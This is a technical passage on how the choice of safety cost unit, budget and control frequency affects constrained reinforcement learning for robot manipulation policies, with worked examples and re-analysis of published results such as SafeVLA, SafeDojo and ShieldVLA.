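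The constraint on the average comes from Altman (1999). Ray and colleagues credit the chance constraint and the constraint on the tail average to *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh, Janson and Pavone, 2015).

A chance constraint limits the share of episodes whose cost reaches some value k. With k = 1, it is a budget on the episode flag. It is easy to explain to non-specialists, but it ignores how far an episode's cost exceeds k. The rare scraper would still meet the example constraint if its one bad episode had 600 collision steps.

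The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. For the rare scraper, the worst 5% are one episode with 200 collision steps and four with none, which average 40. A limit of d on the mean guarantees that CVaR is at most d/α, so a mean limit of 2.32 allows the worst 5% of episodes to average about 46 collision steps. A CVaR below k, in turn, guarantees that fewer than a share α of episodes cost k or more. CVaR takes a lot of data to estimate, because the worst 5% of 200 test episodes are only 10 episodes, and one unusual crash can change their average a lot.

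To keep every episode within a limit, a robot needs to know how much of its budget is left. Sootla and colleagues' Sauté RL (2022) tracks the remaining budget during the episode and gives it to the policy. Brahmanage and Kumar do the same for policies that learn from recorded data. Their method estimates the lowest future cost any policy could achieve after each action, then removes actions whose estimate exceeds the remaining budget. For example, if an arm has 3 collision steps left and an action would wedge it behind a shelf, where getting free takes at least 5 more, the method rules out that action before the arm touches anything. Brahmanage and Kumar explain that tracking the exact remainder is not enough when outcomes are random, and they develop a different update for that case. Their guarantee then covers the expected cost, so an individual episode can still exceed the budget.

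Dalal and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), apply a limit to each state separately. Ray and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\,c(s,a)\,] \le d \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where a is the action that the policy picks in state s. A long clean stretch can't pay for a bad moment later, as it can under an average over the whole episode. If the cost is 0 or 1, d here is the highest acceptable probability of harm at any single step, so a budget of 25 would again mean nothing.

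The strictest version limits the worst step of the episode. It uses a safety score h(s) for each state, with h(s) ≤ 0 meaning safe, and requires the largest score along the whole episode to stay at or below 0. Checking one step at a time isn't enough. An arm that moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s² needs 5 cm to stop, so if it is 2 cm from a glass it will hit the glass, though it hasn't touched anything yet. Brahmanage and Kumar cite Yu and colleagues (2022) for the idea of avoiding such unrecoverable states as well. The test is whether any policy could keep the robot safe from here on:

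$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\; h(s_t) \le 0.$$

Force limits fit this form, with h as the measured force minus the ceiling. A single step at 201 N then breaks the constraint, even if every other step is free of contact.

Eckel and colleagues propose another quantity, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, which measures severity by the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. At the shelf, that run is 40 steps for policy A and 1 for policy B. This distinguishes a scrape from a series of taps, which a step budget cannot do. It doesn't necessarily distinguish rare harm from frequent harm, because if each scraper's contact is unbroken within an episode, the longest run averages 2 steps per episode for all three.

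### Harms that should have no budget

Some people object to setting any budget for certain harms. Ray and colleagues open their paper with the example of robots that work with humans and "should never cause injury to the humans while exploring". Their constraint then permits 25 unsafe steps per episode. That is no contradiction for a simulated robot driving through circles on a floor, but nobody would accept a budget of 25 steps, or even 0.25, for crushing a hand.

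A budget of 0 permits no collisions, and the choice of unit doesn't matter. Cost can't be negative, so an average of 0 means that the cost is 0 in every episode, apart from cases with zero probability. An episode with no collision steps also has no collision events, no contact time and a collision flag of 0. Mean, chance, tail and per-episode limits of 0 all permit the same policies.

A learned policy almost never reaches a cost of exactly 0. With a limit of 0, the multiplier in the update above can only rise, since the mean cost never falls below the limit, and the robot is likely to end up doing as little as possible. Even with a budget of 25, several constrained methods in Tetteh and Fleming's tests earned almost no reward. No finite test can confirm a rate of 0 either. Ray and colleagues also argue for budgets above 0 because most safety requirements have a point beyond which a lower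 cost makes the system no safer in any meaningful way. That is plausible for scuffs on a skirting board but much less so for injuries.

A better answer is to give different harms different constraints. The CMDP allows this, with a separate cost c_i and a separate budget d_i for each kind of harm. Ray and colleagues combined all hazards into one cost, however, and Zhang and colleagues add their five rules together under one limit. A robot could spend that whole limit on touching handsaws. Applying the 20% rule to each of FLaRe's five costs separately would have given these limits:

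| Rule | 20% of FLaRe's cost | Cost after safety training | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1.558 | 0.535 | yes |
| Blind spot | 0.746 | 1.090 | no |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.004 | 0.065 | no |
| Fragile collection | 0.050 | 0.025 | yes |
| Critical point | 0.044 | 0.055 | no |

The policy easily meets the combined limit but would fail three of the five separate ones. The costs for dangerous equipment and critical points are small enough that chance could explain some of their excess, and the policy was not trained on separate limits. But the blind-spot cost is 46% over its limit, and a low corner cost offsets this excess in the combined total.

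The constraint on contact with people should hold whatever the policy outputs, rather than depend on a learned average. A separate safety controller can enforce it by capping speed and force whenever a person is near. The engineer can keep a budget for damage to furniture. The policy still needs a cost for triggering the controller, or it may learn to rely on the controller and spend much of its time stopped.

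## Training a policy on each unit

A cost enters training through two numbers, an estimate of the future cost of each action and a weight on that cost. Zhang and colleagues use PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in small steps, and repeat this loop:

1. The policy runs in 32 simulators for 128 steps each, which gives 4,096 steps of data.
2. A cost critic, a network that predicts the discounted cost still to come from a given state, provides a baseline for the cost advantage Â^c. The advantage is positive for an action that led to more cost than the critic predicted. A reward advantage Â^r comes from a second critic in the same way.
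3. PPO makes actions with a high combined advantage Â more likely.
4. The Lagrange multiplier λ moves in proportion to J − d, the average episode cost minus the budget.

Without PPO's clipping, which limits the size of each change, the last two steps use

$$\hat A = \frac{\hat A^{r} - \lambda \hat A^{c}}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J - d)\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues start λ at 0.001 and set α to 0.035. Their starting model has an average cost of 13.5 on the object-finding task, so with a limit of 2.32 the first update adds about 0.39 to λ. Cost usually falls below the limit within about a million steps, or 250 of the run's roughly 3,700 updates.

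The update rule can affect a policy's final cost even when the unit and the limit stay the same. Two variants that Zhang and colleagues tried ended with costs of 1.64 and 3.33 on this task, and the second is over the limit.

### How the unit changes the multiplier

Suppose a policy scrapes the shelf for 40 steps at 20 Hz in every episode because the shortcut adds 2 to its reward. Each budget is 20% of the policy's present cost, and α is 0.035. Ignoring discounting, λ behaves very differently in each unit:

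| Unit | J | d | First change in λ | λ that cancels the gain | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision steps | 40 | 8 | +1.12 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Contact time | 2 s | 0.4 s | +0.056 | 1 | 18 |
| Collision events | 1 | 0.2 | +0.028 | 2 | 72 |
| Episode flag | 1 | 0.2 | +0.028 | 2 | 72 |

With collision steps, the first update makes λ 22 times larger than needed, and the policy may become so cautious that it stops doing the task. With collision events, the scrape still earns more reward than the penalty removes for 71 updates.

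A change of unit that multiplies the cost and the budget by a constant k can be corrected for exactly. To keep the same penalty, λ has to be divided by k. Since J − d is also k times as large, α has to be divided by k². Going from steps to seconds at 20 Hz means k = 0.05, so α rises from 0.035 to 14 and the starting λ from 0.001 to 0.02. If α stayed at 0.035, the penalty would respond 400 times more slowly. The divisor 1 + λ also has to become 1 + kλ, or the policy's updates will shrink.

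Two common design choices weaken this dependence. Some methods divide the cost advantage by its standard deviation, which removes the unit from the policy update, so α only has to be divided by k. Updating λ with an optimiser such as Adam removes another factor of k, because the optimiser scales each step by the recent size of the gradient.

The number of steps per event differs between policies (about 11 for policy A at the shelf and 1 for policy B) and changes as a policy learns, so no constant k converts steps into events. Anyone who switches between these units has to tune α again.

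Units with small budgets also make λ noisy. A batch of 4,096 steps holds about seven episodes of 600 steps. If the flag budget is 0.05 and the policy meets it exactly, 70% of batches contain no violation, and a single violation gives J = 0.14. λ drifts down most of the time and occasionally jumps. Averaging J over the last 100 episodes makes λ steadier, but it then reacts later when the policy gets worse.

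### Costs that depend on the past

A per-step contact cost needs no memory, but the other units do. As with the onset cost, the critic's input has to contain whatever the cost depends on:

| Cost | What to add to the state |
|---|---|
| 1 at the start of each event | whether the previous step had contact |
| The same, with short gaps merged | the number of steps since the last contact |
| 1 at the first violation of the episode | whether a violation has already happened |
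| A limit on every episode's total | the remaining budget |

For the first violation, let v_t be 1 if there was a violation before step t, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$c_t = h_t\,(1 - v_t), \qquad v_{t+1} = \max(v_t, h_t), \qquad v_0 = 0,$$

and the costs of an episode add up to its flag. Suppose an arm often passes close to the shelf, and half of those passes come after an earlier violation. Touching the shelf costs 1 in a clean episode and 0 in the others. A critic without v_t sees the same picture in both cases and predicts 0.5, which is half the correct cost for a first violation.

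Some VLAs can partly reconstruct this from memory. Zhang and colleagues' model takes in the last 100 steps of observations and actions, so it may recognise a recent collision, but it can't recognise one from 150 steps ago or one that neither camera showed.

The bit v_t can go to the critic alone or to both the critic and the policy. A policy that receives it can learn to be careful until the first violation and careless afterwards, which is the best strategy under a flag cost. If only the critic receives it, the policy has to act the same way before and after the first violation, unless it can infer the violation from its own history. Keeping the bit from the policy therefore seems safer, and the finished robot then needs no contact sensor to supply it.

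The remaining budget is a number instead of a bit. In Sauté RL, Sootla and colleagues give it to the policy. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, use it differently, to train robot hands that pass objects to each other. They compute

$$b_t = d - \sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{j} c_j,$$

which is the budget left at step t. Two policies propose an action at each step, a fixed guide trained on recorded data and a learner that is still improving. A critic estimates the future cost of each proposal. The guide's action goes ahead if its estimate fits the remaining budget and is not much higher than the learner's. If it fails either test, the learner's action goes ahead, provided that it fits the budget. If neither fits, the robot takes the cheaper one.

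Suppose the limit is 30 and a hand has already used 22, leaving 8 (ignoring discounting). If the guide's action has an estimated cost of 10 and the learner's has 6, the learner acts. If the learner's estimate is 12 instead, both actions exceed the remaining 8 and the guide acts.

The guide acts only in the early steps of an episode, and only for the first 40,000 training iterations. After that the learner acts alone, and Yu and colleagues do not describe the remaining budget as one of its inputs. The budget therefore affects the learner's training data, while the finished policy has an ordinary limit on its average cost.

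### Incentives under each unit

Once λ is set, the policy pays for each unit of cost it adds. The following table gives the added cost of three things an arm can do near a shelf:

| Unit | Touching for the first time | Staying in contact for one more step | Letting go and touching again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Collision events | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Episode flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |

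A per-step cost encourages the policy to let go quickly, but it assigns a low cost to short, hard hits. Suppose a jar blocks the arm, which can push it aside gently over 20 steps or knock it away in one. The push gets a cost of 20 and the knock a cost of 1, although the knock is more likely to break the jar. Scaling the cost by force reduces this problem.

An event cost makes contact free once it has begun. Suppose an arm's elbow is resting on a door and the arm has to move for another 3 s. If it lifts the elbow, there is a 30% chance that it touches the door again, so lifting adds 0.3 to the expected cost. Dragging the elbow adds nothing. We can fix this by adding a cost for duration:

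$$c_t = w_e\, z_t(1 - z_{t-1}) + w_s\, h_t\,\Delta t.$$

With w_e = 1 per event and w_s = 1 per second, the cost of dragging is 3, and the cost of lifting is about 0.3 plus a small amount for contact time.

A flag cost does not increase after the first violation in an episode, so for the rest of the episode the policy has the same incentives as one trained for task success alone. A policy that meets a flag budget of 0.05 could do unlimited damage in one episode out of 20.

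### Ending the episode at the first violation

Many training setups stop the episode when the robot hits something. An episode can then have at most one collision step, so the step count, the event count and the flag are all equal. The critic needs no extra bit, since no step follows a violation. (Early stopping also distorts the rates that people report, which is a separate problem.)

However, ending the episode on contact can make crashing the better option if the reward at each step is negative. In *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026), a simulated arm has to reach a target near an upright cylinder. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the target, with a bonus for reaching it, and the episode ends on contact with the cylinder or after 400 steps. An arm that hovers half a metre from the target for all 400 steps gets a total reward of −200, whereas one that hits the cylinder at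 step 20 gets −10. For a policy that can't yet reach the target, λ has to exceed 190 before hovering scores better than crashing. At Zhang and colleagues' α of 0.035, a flag cost raises λ by at most 0.035 per update, so reaching 190 would take more than 5,400 updates, which is longer than their whole run on the object-finding task.

Tayal and Nambi do not report any deliberate crashing, and their method may prevent it by other means. The simplest remedy is to reward progress instead of penalising distance. Their wheeled-robot task does this, with a reward of twice the distance gained at each step plus small bonuses, so the robot gains nothing by ending the episode early. Another remedy is to penalise a crash by the largest penalty the robot could have received over the remaining steps.

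Stopping the episode at a collision also means that the policy never practises what to do next. A kitchen robot will sometimes bump into a cupboard, and a policy trained this way won't have practised backing off. One compromise is to let episodes continue for a second or two after contact, with a cost on every step.

### Which step gets the cost

Zhang and colleagues place the cost of a multi-step violation at its last step, but the mistake usually happens earlier. With their settings, an action k steps before the cost initially receives 0.94^k of it. If a robot turns away from a chair and backs into it 30 steps later, the turn initially receives 16% of the cost. The share grows as the critic learns that turning away from a nearby chair is risky, but the critic needs data to learn this.

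Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They assigned the cost to the last step to avoid the bias of hand-written rules about blame, and they suggest that better rules could speed up learning. Spreading the cost evenly over the sequence would keep the total at 1 and assign more of it to early steps, but it would also penalize harmless steps in between. For a falling knife, the natural choice is to assign the cost to the step at which the robot tipped it.

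An event cost avoids much of this problem because it is added when contact begins, just after the approach that caused it. The worst choice is an episode flag added at the end. In a 600-step episode, the cost of a collision at step 100 would be added 500 steps later, and almost none of it would be credited to the action that caused the collision.

Tayal and Nambi tried to recover step-level information from such a flag, using one label per training episode that recorded whether anything unsafe had happened. They had a vision-language model score every camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle was, and fitted the scores to the episode labels with a simple regression. They then tested whether the result could tell unsafe frames from safe ones just before contact. On the wheeled-robot task, the first version did no better than chance (0.500 on a scale where 1 is perfect).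 A larger model and two more questions raised this to 0.608, still weak. Where the simulator can log contact at every step, training on that log is much easier.

### Units in three recent methods

Recent methods often train on one unit and report another:

| Method | Cost that the policy trains on | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDojo | mean of the 16 highest contact probabilities in an imagined episode | safe success, collision-free episodes, collision steps |
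| ShieldVLA | worst safety margin from the present step onwards | success with no violation, summed cost |
| RBGA | discounted sum of a graded cost | success, summed cost |

*SafeDojo* trains a VLA inside a learned video simulator. A network predicts the probability of contact at each step, and an episode's cost is the average of the 16 highest probabilities. With perfect predictions, an episode with a single one-step tap would have a cost of 1/16, and one with 16 or more contact steps would have a cost of 1. At the shelf, policy A would score 1 and policy B 0.625. Using only the highest probability would make the cost show only whether any contact occurred, while averaging all of them would give the share of steps in contact.

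The budget is 0.2, equivalent to 3.2 steps of certain collision per episode. The chosen policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, but the paper notes that this does not show that the policy stays within the budget when it runs on a robot.

The policy update compares 16 imagined attempts at the same task and gives each a cost advantage, its distance from the group's average cost in standard deviations. The unit has a large effect here. Suppose one attempt scrapes for 40 steps, one taps for a single step and fourteen are clean:

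| Unit | Scrape | Tap | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision steps | +3.87 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Collision events | +2.65 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Mean of the 16 highest | +3.87 | −0.02 | −0.27 |

A positive number means the update discourages the attempt. When we count steps, the tap is better than average, so the update slightly encourages it. The update discourages the tap only when we count events.

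Because the cost lies between 0 and 1, the multiplier λ also moves slowly. *SafeDojo* sets α to 0.05, so an average cost of 0.1 lowers λ by only 0.005 per update. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, so the starting value matters a great deal. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. In a separate test that started at 0.3, safe success was 48% when λ was adapted and 46% when it was fixed. That is a difference of one episode if the test used 50 episodes, as the main results for that task appear to.

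*SafeDojo* reports collision-free episodes and collision steps for each of the 16 tasks on Level I of SafeLIBERO, the level used for training. The first two columns below are averages over those tasks, and the third is the average number of collision steps divided by the share of episodes with a collision.

| Method | Collision-free episodes | Collision steps per episode | Steps per episode with a collision |
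|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety cost | 61.4% | 19.4 | 50 |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 16.1 | 56 |
| AEGIS | 81.5% | 10.8 | 59 |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 10.6 | 39 |

SafeDojo and SafeVLA are almost level on the per-episode collision flag, but SafeDojo has a third fewer collision steps, so most of its advantage over SafeVLA in avoiding harm comes from shorter contact. AEGIS is the best by the flag. On the task of taking a bowl from a cabinet, it had the most collision-free episodes of the seven methods (66%) but also the most collision steps (47.7 per episode on average, or about 140 in each episode with a collision). SafeDojo had 58% collision-free episodes and averaged 10.9 collision steps. On this task, AEGIS's arm seems to stay in contact once it touches something.

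ShieldVLA uses a critic that estimates the worst safety margin from the present step onwards. The margin ℓ is positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation. Writing o for the camera image, a for the action and o′ and a′ for the next ones, the critic satisfies

$$Q(o,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(o) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(o),\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(o',a')\big]\Big\}.$$

The policy trains on reward alone when Q is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it trains only to raise Q, with a weight that rises when the average episode cost is over budget. The critic's estimate covers only the future, so it needs no record of past violations, and a second collision counts as much as the first.

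If the margin is −5 during contact, the formula's minimum is −5 whether the arm lets go or stays as it is. An exact critic would therefore give the arm no reason to let go, as with an event cost, though it would discourage pressing harder. A learned critic is only approximate and may behave better.

Tayal and Nambi count an episode as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation. Their cost is a sum over the episode.

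| Task | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 0.22 | 0.32 | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot | 0.34 | 0.54 | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Find an object | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Find it, then pick it up | 0.34 | 0.49 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Arm near a cylinder | 0.34 | 0.45 | 13.4 | 3.50 |

ShieldVLA is better in every row. The paper gives an average cost reduction of 57%, but the reductions in the rows average 47%, and the summed cost falls by 55%. The cost in the last row can't be a count of collision steps, because contact ends the episode and the count could not exceed 1. It probably includes steps spent too close to the cylinder.

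The SafeVLA figures also show that a limit on summed cost is a poor guide to how many episodes are free of violations. Its cost on the object-finding task is close to the 1.854 that Zhang and colleagues reported, but their success rate of 0.865 includes episodes with violations. If the two papers tested the same policy, about a third of its successes included a violation.

### Training one policy on two units

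No published experiment appears to train the same policy on two of these units with everything else fixed. The comparisons between SafeVLA, SafeDojo and ShieldVLA change the learning method along with the cost, so they can't isolate the effect of the unit. Yu and colleagues replaced their benchmark's yes-or-no cost with a graded one before running their experiments, so their limit of 30 is no longer a number of unsafe steps. They report that cost stayed near this limit on four tasks, with higher reward and success than with six other methods.

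The closest test is by Tayal and Nambi, who trained one version of ShieldVLA with a yes-or-no collision signal and another with the graded margin from the vision-language model. On the wheeled robot, the yes-or-no signal gave lower success (0.31 vs. 0.54) and lower cost (2.80 vs. 6.90) than the graded margin. On the find-and-pick-up task, it gave higher success (0.60 vs. 0.49) and higher cost (7.14 vs. 5.50). This shows that the signal affects the finished policy, but both versions use the same worst-case critic, so the experiment doesn't compare counting cost by step with counting it by event.

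A direct test would take little extra work for anyone who already has a training setup. It would train copies of one model separately on step, event and flag costs, with each budget set to 20% of the model's initial cost in that unit and α tuned separately for each. It would then score every resulting policy in all the units from the same contact logs. If the incentives described above are right, training on events should produce fewer but longer contacts than training on steps, and training on the flag should produce the most contact after the first violation.

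## Correcting for control frequency

If an engineer lowers the control frequency of the arm at the shelf from 20 Hz to 5 Hz, a press that lasts 1 s covers 5 control steps instead of 20. A cost of 1 per collision step then falls by three quarters even if the arm moves exactly as before. If the engineer keeps the step budget from the 20 Hz version, it would permit four times as much contact time.

### How each unit scales

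Let a contact last τ seconds and let f be the control frequency, so each control step lasts 1/f seconds. The number of collision steps depends on f and on how the log reduces continuous contact to one entry per step. An instant reading records contact only if the bodies are touching at one chosen moment, such as the end of the step. An interval reading records contact if they touch at any moment during the step. If the contact begins at a random point within a step, the average number of collision steps is

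$$\text{instant reading: } f\tau, \qquad \text{interval reading: } f\tau + 1.$$

The instants are 1/f seconds apart, so a contact of τ seconds includes fτ of them on average. Under interval reading, the contact counts in the step where it begins and in one more step for each boundary it crosses, for an average of 1 + fτ steps.

For a 1 s press at 20 Hz, the two readings give 20 and 21 steps. They differ much more for a 5 ms knock. Instant reading misses nine in ten such knocks and records the rest as 0.05 s of contact. Interval reading records every knock, but as at least 0.05 s of contact.

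For a whole episode, let τ be the total duration of its N contacts. If the gaps between contacts are at least two steps long, the averages are:

| Unit | Instant reading | Interval reading |
|---|---|---|
| Collision steps | fτ | fτ + N |
| Contact time (steps × 1/f) | τ | τ + N/f |
| Collision events | N, less the contacts it misses | N |
| Episode flag | 1, unless it misses every contact | 1 |

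Collision steps therefore grow in proportion to the control frequency f when contacts are long, while the other units stay roughly constant. Under interval reading, collision steps also depend on the number of events. A robot with 2 s of contact in 4 events averages 104 collision steps at 50 Hz, of which 100 come from contact duration and 4 from the number of events. At 1 Hz it averages 6, of which 2 come from duration and 4 from the number of events.

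### The shelf records at lower frequencies

The two shelf records show the effect on a ranking. Keeping every fourth step gives an instant reading at 5 Hz. Combining every four steps into one gives an interval reading at 5 Hz, and combining every twenty gives one at 1 Hz.

| Log | Steps, A | Steps, B | Events, A | Events, B | Time, A | Time, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 Hz | 43 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 2.15 s | 0.5 s |
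| Instant, 5 Hz | 11 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2.2 s | 1 s |
| Interval, 5 Hz | 12 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2.4 s | 2 s |
| Interval, 1 Hz | 4 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 4 s | 10 s |

A has over four times as many collision steps as B at 20 Hz, but B has two and a half times as many as A at 1 Hz, although neither arm's motion has changed. A's scrape drops from 40 steps to 2, while B's taps are far enough apart that each still counts as a separate step. By event count, B is worse in every row.

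The formula for interval reading gives the frequency at which the ranking changes. Setting fτ + N equal for the two policies gives

$$f = \frac{N_B - N_A}{\tau_A - \tau_B} = \frac{10 - 4}{2.15 - 0.5} \approx 3.6 \text{ Hz}.$$

At 4 Hz, the actual records have 10 collision steps each. The small discrepancy arises because A's contacts don't begin at random points within a step and two of its taps are very close together.

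The result of instant reading depends on where the sampling starts. The row in the table starts at step 0. If it started at step 1, B would have no collision steps and its episode flag would be 0. Over the four possible starting points, B's count is 5, 0, 5 and 0, and A's is 11, 10, 11 and 11. The averages for B and A, 2.5 and 10.75 steps, correspond to exactly 0.5 s and 2.15 s. Instant reading is therefore a fair way to estimate contact time over many episodes, but a poor basis for an episode flag. Interval reading records every contact in the original log but overstates how long contacts last.

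### From physics steps to control steps

In a simulator, the engineer can avoid this trade-off because physics steps are much shorter than control steps. With physics steps of 0.002 s, a control step contains 25 of them at 20 Hz and 100 at 5 Hz. The table gives the cost of a 6 ms knock in the middle of a control step and of a 1 s press, under four ways of combining the physics steps.

| Cost of one control step | Knock of 6 ms | Press of 1 s, 20 Hz | Press of 1 s, 5 Hz |
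|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the last physics step has contact | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 if any physics step has contact (maximum) | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Number of physics steps with contact (sum) | 3 | 500 | 500 |
| Seconds with contact (sum × 0.002 s) | 0.006 | 1 | 1 |

The sum no longer depends on the control frequency, but it still depends on the physics step. Converting it to seconds removes both dependences.

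A good log therefore stores the seconds of contact, the number of new contacts and the highest force for each control step. Adding up the seconds and new contacts over a group of steps, and taking the largest force, gives the same record as logging at a lower frequency from the start. If the event count treats contacts separated by short gaps as one event, the code has to merge them at the physics rate, before it combines the steps.

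Fan and colleagues warn about the smoothing of brief impacts. Logging at the physics rate doesn't undo this smoothing, so the peak force of a brief impact can still depend on the length of the physics step. Two laboratories that compare peak forces need the same physics step as well as the same control frequency. This matters most for one-step force violations like those typical of LIBERO.

The rule for combining physics steps also changes what a minimum duration means. Fan and colleagues equate their two-step rule with 100 ms. Under interval reading, however, a 5 ms knock that crosses a control-step boundary registers in two consecutive steps and counts as sustained. At 20 Hz, this happens to one in ten 5 ms knocks. Under instant reading, an unbroken contact must last at least 50 ms to register in two consecutive steps. An engineer who wants to ignore contacts shorter than 100 ms should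 measure contact duration at the physics rate.

### Charging an action chunk

A cost of 1 for each action chunk that contains any contact is an interval reading at the chunk frequency. For the shelf arm, chunks of 4 commands give the 5 Hz totals of 12 and 10, and chunks of 20 commands give the 1 Hz totals of 4 and 10. Lengthening the chunks from 4 to 20 commands cuts A's cost by two thirds without changing its motion, so comparing policies with different chunk lengths would favour the one with longer chunks. A cost of 1 for each command with contact gives 43 and 10 for every chunk length.

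Only commands that the robot carries out should have a cost. *CoFreeVLA* plans 16 actions at a time for a two-armed robot, executes the first and then plans again. Its collision estimator learns from a label that is 1 if the arms would collide anywhere in the 16 planned actions. The label works well as a warning, but summing it as a cost would count one collision up to 16 times, because the same collision can lie within up to 16 successive plans.

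The warning depends on the control frequency. If each action lasts one update of the VLA, which runs at 10 Hz, 16 actions cover 1.6 s, and an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 40 cm. At 30 Hz, 16 actions would cover 0.53 s and 13 cm. *CoFreeVLA* blocks a plan when the estimated collision risk exceeds 0.85. At 30 Hz, that threshold would apply to the risk over a third of the time, so the engineer would have to retune it. The estimator also predicts the time to collision in seconds, which means the same thing at any frequency.

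*CoFreeVLA* reports the share of trials with a self-collision, which fell from 0.54 to 0.23 on average across six base policies and five tasks. This figure is the same whether the log is kept at the VLA's 10 Hz or the controller's 30 Hz, as long as it records every collision. But the experiments kept both frequencies and the number of planned actions fixed, so they don't show whether a faster policy or a shorter plan would reduce collisions.

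### Rescaling the budget and the discount

To keep a budget of d collision steps equally strict when the frequency changes from f to f′, we multiply it by the ratio of the frequencies:

$$d' = d\,\frac{f'}{f}.$$

A budget of 20 collision steps at 20 Hz allows 1 s of contact, so the equivalent budget at 5 Hz is 5 steps. Budgets in seconds, collision events or flagged episodes need no conversion when the control frequency changes.

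Rescaling the budget works only for the part of the count that is proportional to f. Policy B has 10 collision steps at 20 Hz, half the budget of 20. Under interval reading at 5 Hz, the same motion still has 10 collision steps, twice the rescaled budget of 5. A budget in seconds, measured at the physics rate, avoids this problem.

The discount factor needs a correction too. The general argument comes from Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, who treat a robot's control steps as slices of continuous time. If γ is the discount per second and each step lasts δt seconds, they set

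$$\gamma_{\delta t} = \gamma^{\delta t}, \qquad r_{\delta t} = r\,\delta t,$$

where r is the reward per second. The total reward then approaches a fixed value as the steps get shorter. The same scaling works for a cost per second of contact. It should not be applied to an event cost, which is a one-time charge: multiplying it by δt would make a crash half as expensive whenever the frequency doubled.

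With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the weight of a cost halves every 69 steps, which is 3.4 s at 20 Hz but 13.8 s at 5 Hz. To keep the half-life at 3.4 s, the factor at 5 Hz has to be 0.99⁴ = 0.961. At 50 Hz, a factor of 0.99 has a half-life of only 1.4 s, so an arm would give little weight to a collision that its present movement will cause in five seconds. As Tallec and colleagues point out, a system that keeps the same factor while its steps get shorter becomes increasingly short-sighted.

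The same problem arises when a training method applies the discount once per chunk. With chunks of 10 commands at 20 Hz, a factor of 0.99 per chunk has a half-life of 34 s, longer than the 30 s episode. A factor of 0.904 per chunk matches 0.99 per command.

Several other settings are also in steps. This table converts a set of 20 Hz values so that each keeps its meaning at 5 Hz and 50 Hz:

| Setting | 5 Hz | 20 Hz | 50 Hz |
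|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 1 s of contact, in steps | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Discount factor | 0.961 | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| PPO's credit factor | 0.815 | 0.95 | 0.980 |
| Longest gap merged in an event count (0.2 s) | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Shortest contact that counts (0.1 s) | under 1 step | 2 | 5 |
| Length of the policy's memory (5 s) | 25 | 100 | 250 |
| Highest chance of harm in one step | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

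PPO assigns a share of each cost to earlier actions, and multiplies that share by the credit factor and the discount factor for each step further back. With the 20 Hz values, an action taken 1 s before a collision initially receives 29% of the cost. If the engineer raised the frequency to 50 Hz without changing either factor, the same action would receive 5%. The policy would then learn mostly from actions taken just before impact, when the arm may no longer be able to stop.

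The bottom row applies to limits on each step, like those of Dalal and colleagues. A limit of 0.1% on the chance of harm per step allows a chance of about 2% per second at 20 Hz and 0.5% at 5 Hz, so the same limit is four times as strict at 5 Hz.

If the cost is counted in control steps, going from 20 Hz to 5 Hz also changes the unit of the Lagrange multiplier, so the multiplier's step size has to rise sixteenfold. Measuring the cost in seconds avoids this.

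### Learning with very short steps

Raising the control frequency can make a cost harder to learn even after these corrections. Some methods choose between actions by estimating each action's Q-value, the total reward or cost that will follow it. Tallec and colleagues prove that the gap between the Q-values of different actions shrinks in proportion to the length of the step, because an action that lasts only briefly hardly changes what happens next. In continuous time, all actions in a given state would have the same Q-value, so the estimates could not rank them.

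Suppose an arm is leaning on a door at a cost of 1 per second. Leaning for one more step before letting go costs 0.05 at 20 Hz and 0.01 at 100 Hz. If the cost estimates are typically off by 0.03, they are usually accurate enough at 20 Hz for the policy to let go now, but at 100 Hz the typical error is three times the difference.

They fix this by learning two quantities separately, the value of the state and the advantage of each action divided by the length of the step. The division keeps the advantage from vanishing. They also show that the learning rates have to shrink in proportion to the step. If the rates shrink faster, the network stops learning as the steps get shorter, and if they shrink more slowly, its parameters can grow without limit.

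They compared this method with DDPG, a standard method based on Q-values, on five simulated control tasks. Their method gave reasonable results across step lengths on three of them: a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. DDPG got worse with shorter steps on the four-legged robot and on a running robot called Half-Cheetah. But their method also varied with step length on Half-Cheetah, and noise obscured the results on the fifth task.

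None of Tallec and colleagues' tests had a safety cost or a budget. They also left out PPO and similar methods, which they say may be insensitive to step length in some setups. The argument about Q-values is therefore most relevant to methods that compare actions by their estimated future cost, like those of Brahmanage and Kumar. For Zhang and colleagues, who used PPO, it is only a reason to check whether step length affects the results.

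Contact also violates the proof's assumption that a state's value changes smoothly with the state. Under an event cost, the last action before an arm touches a shelf can add a full unit of cost, however short the step is. The difficulty is greater for earlier actions, which each move the arm only slightly closer to the shelf.

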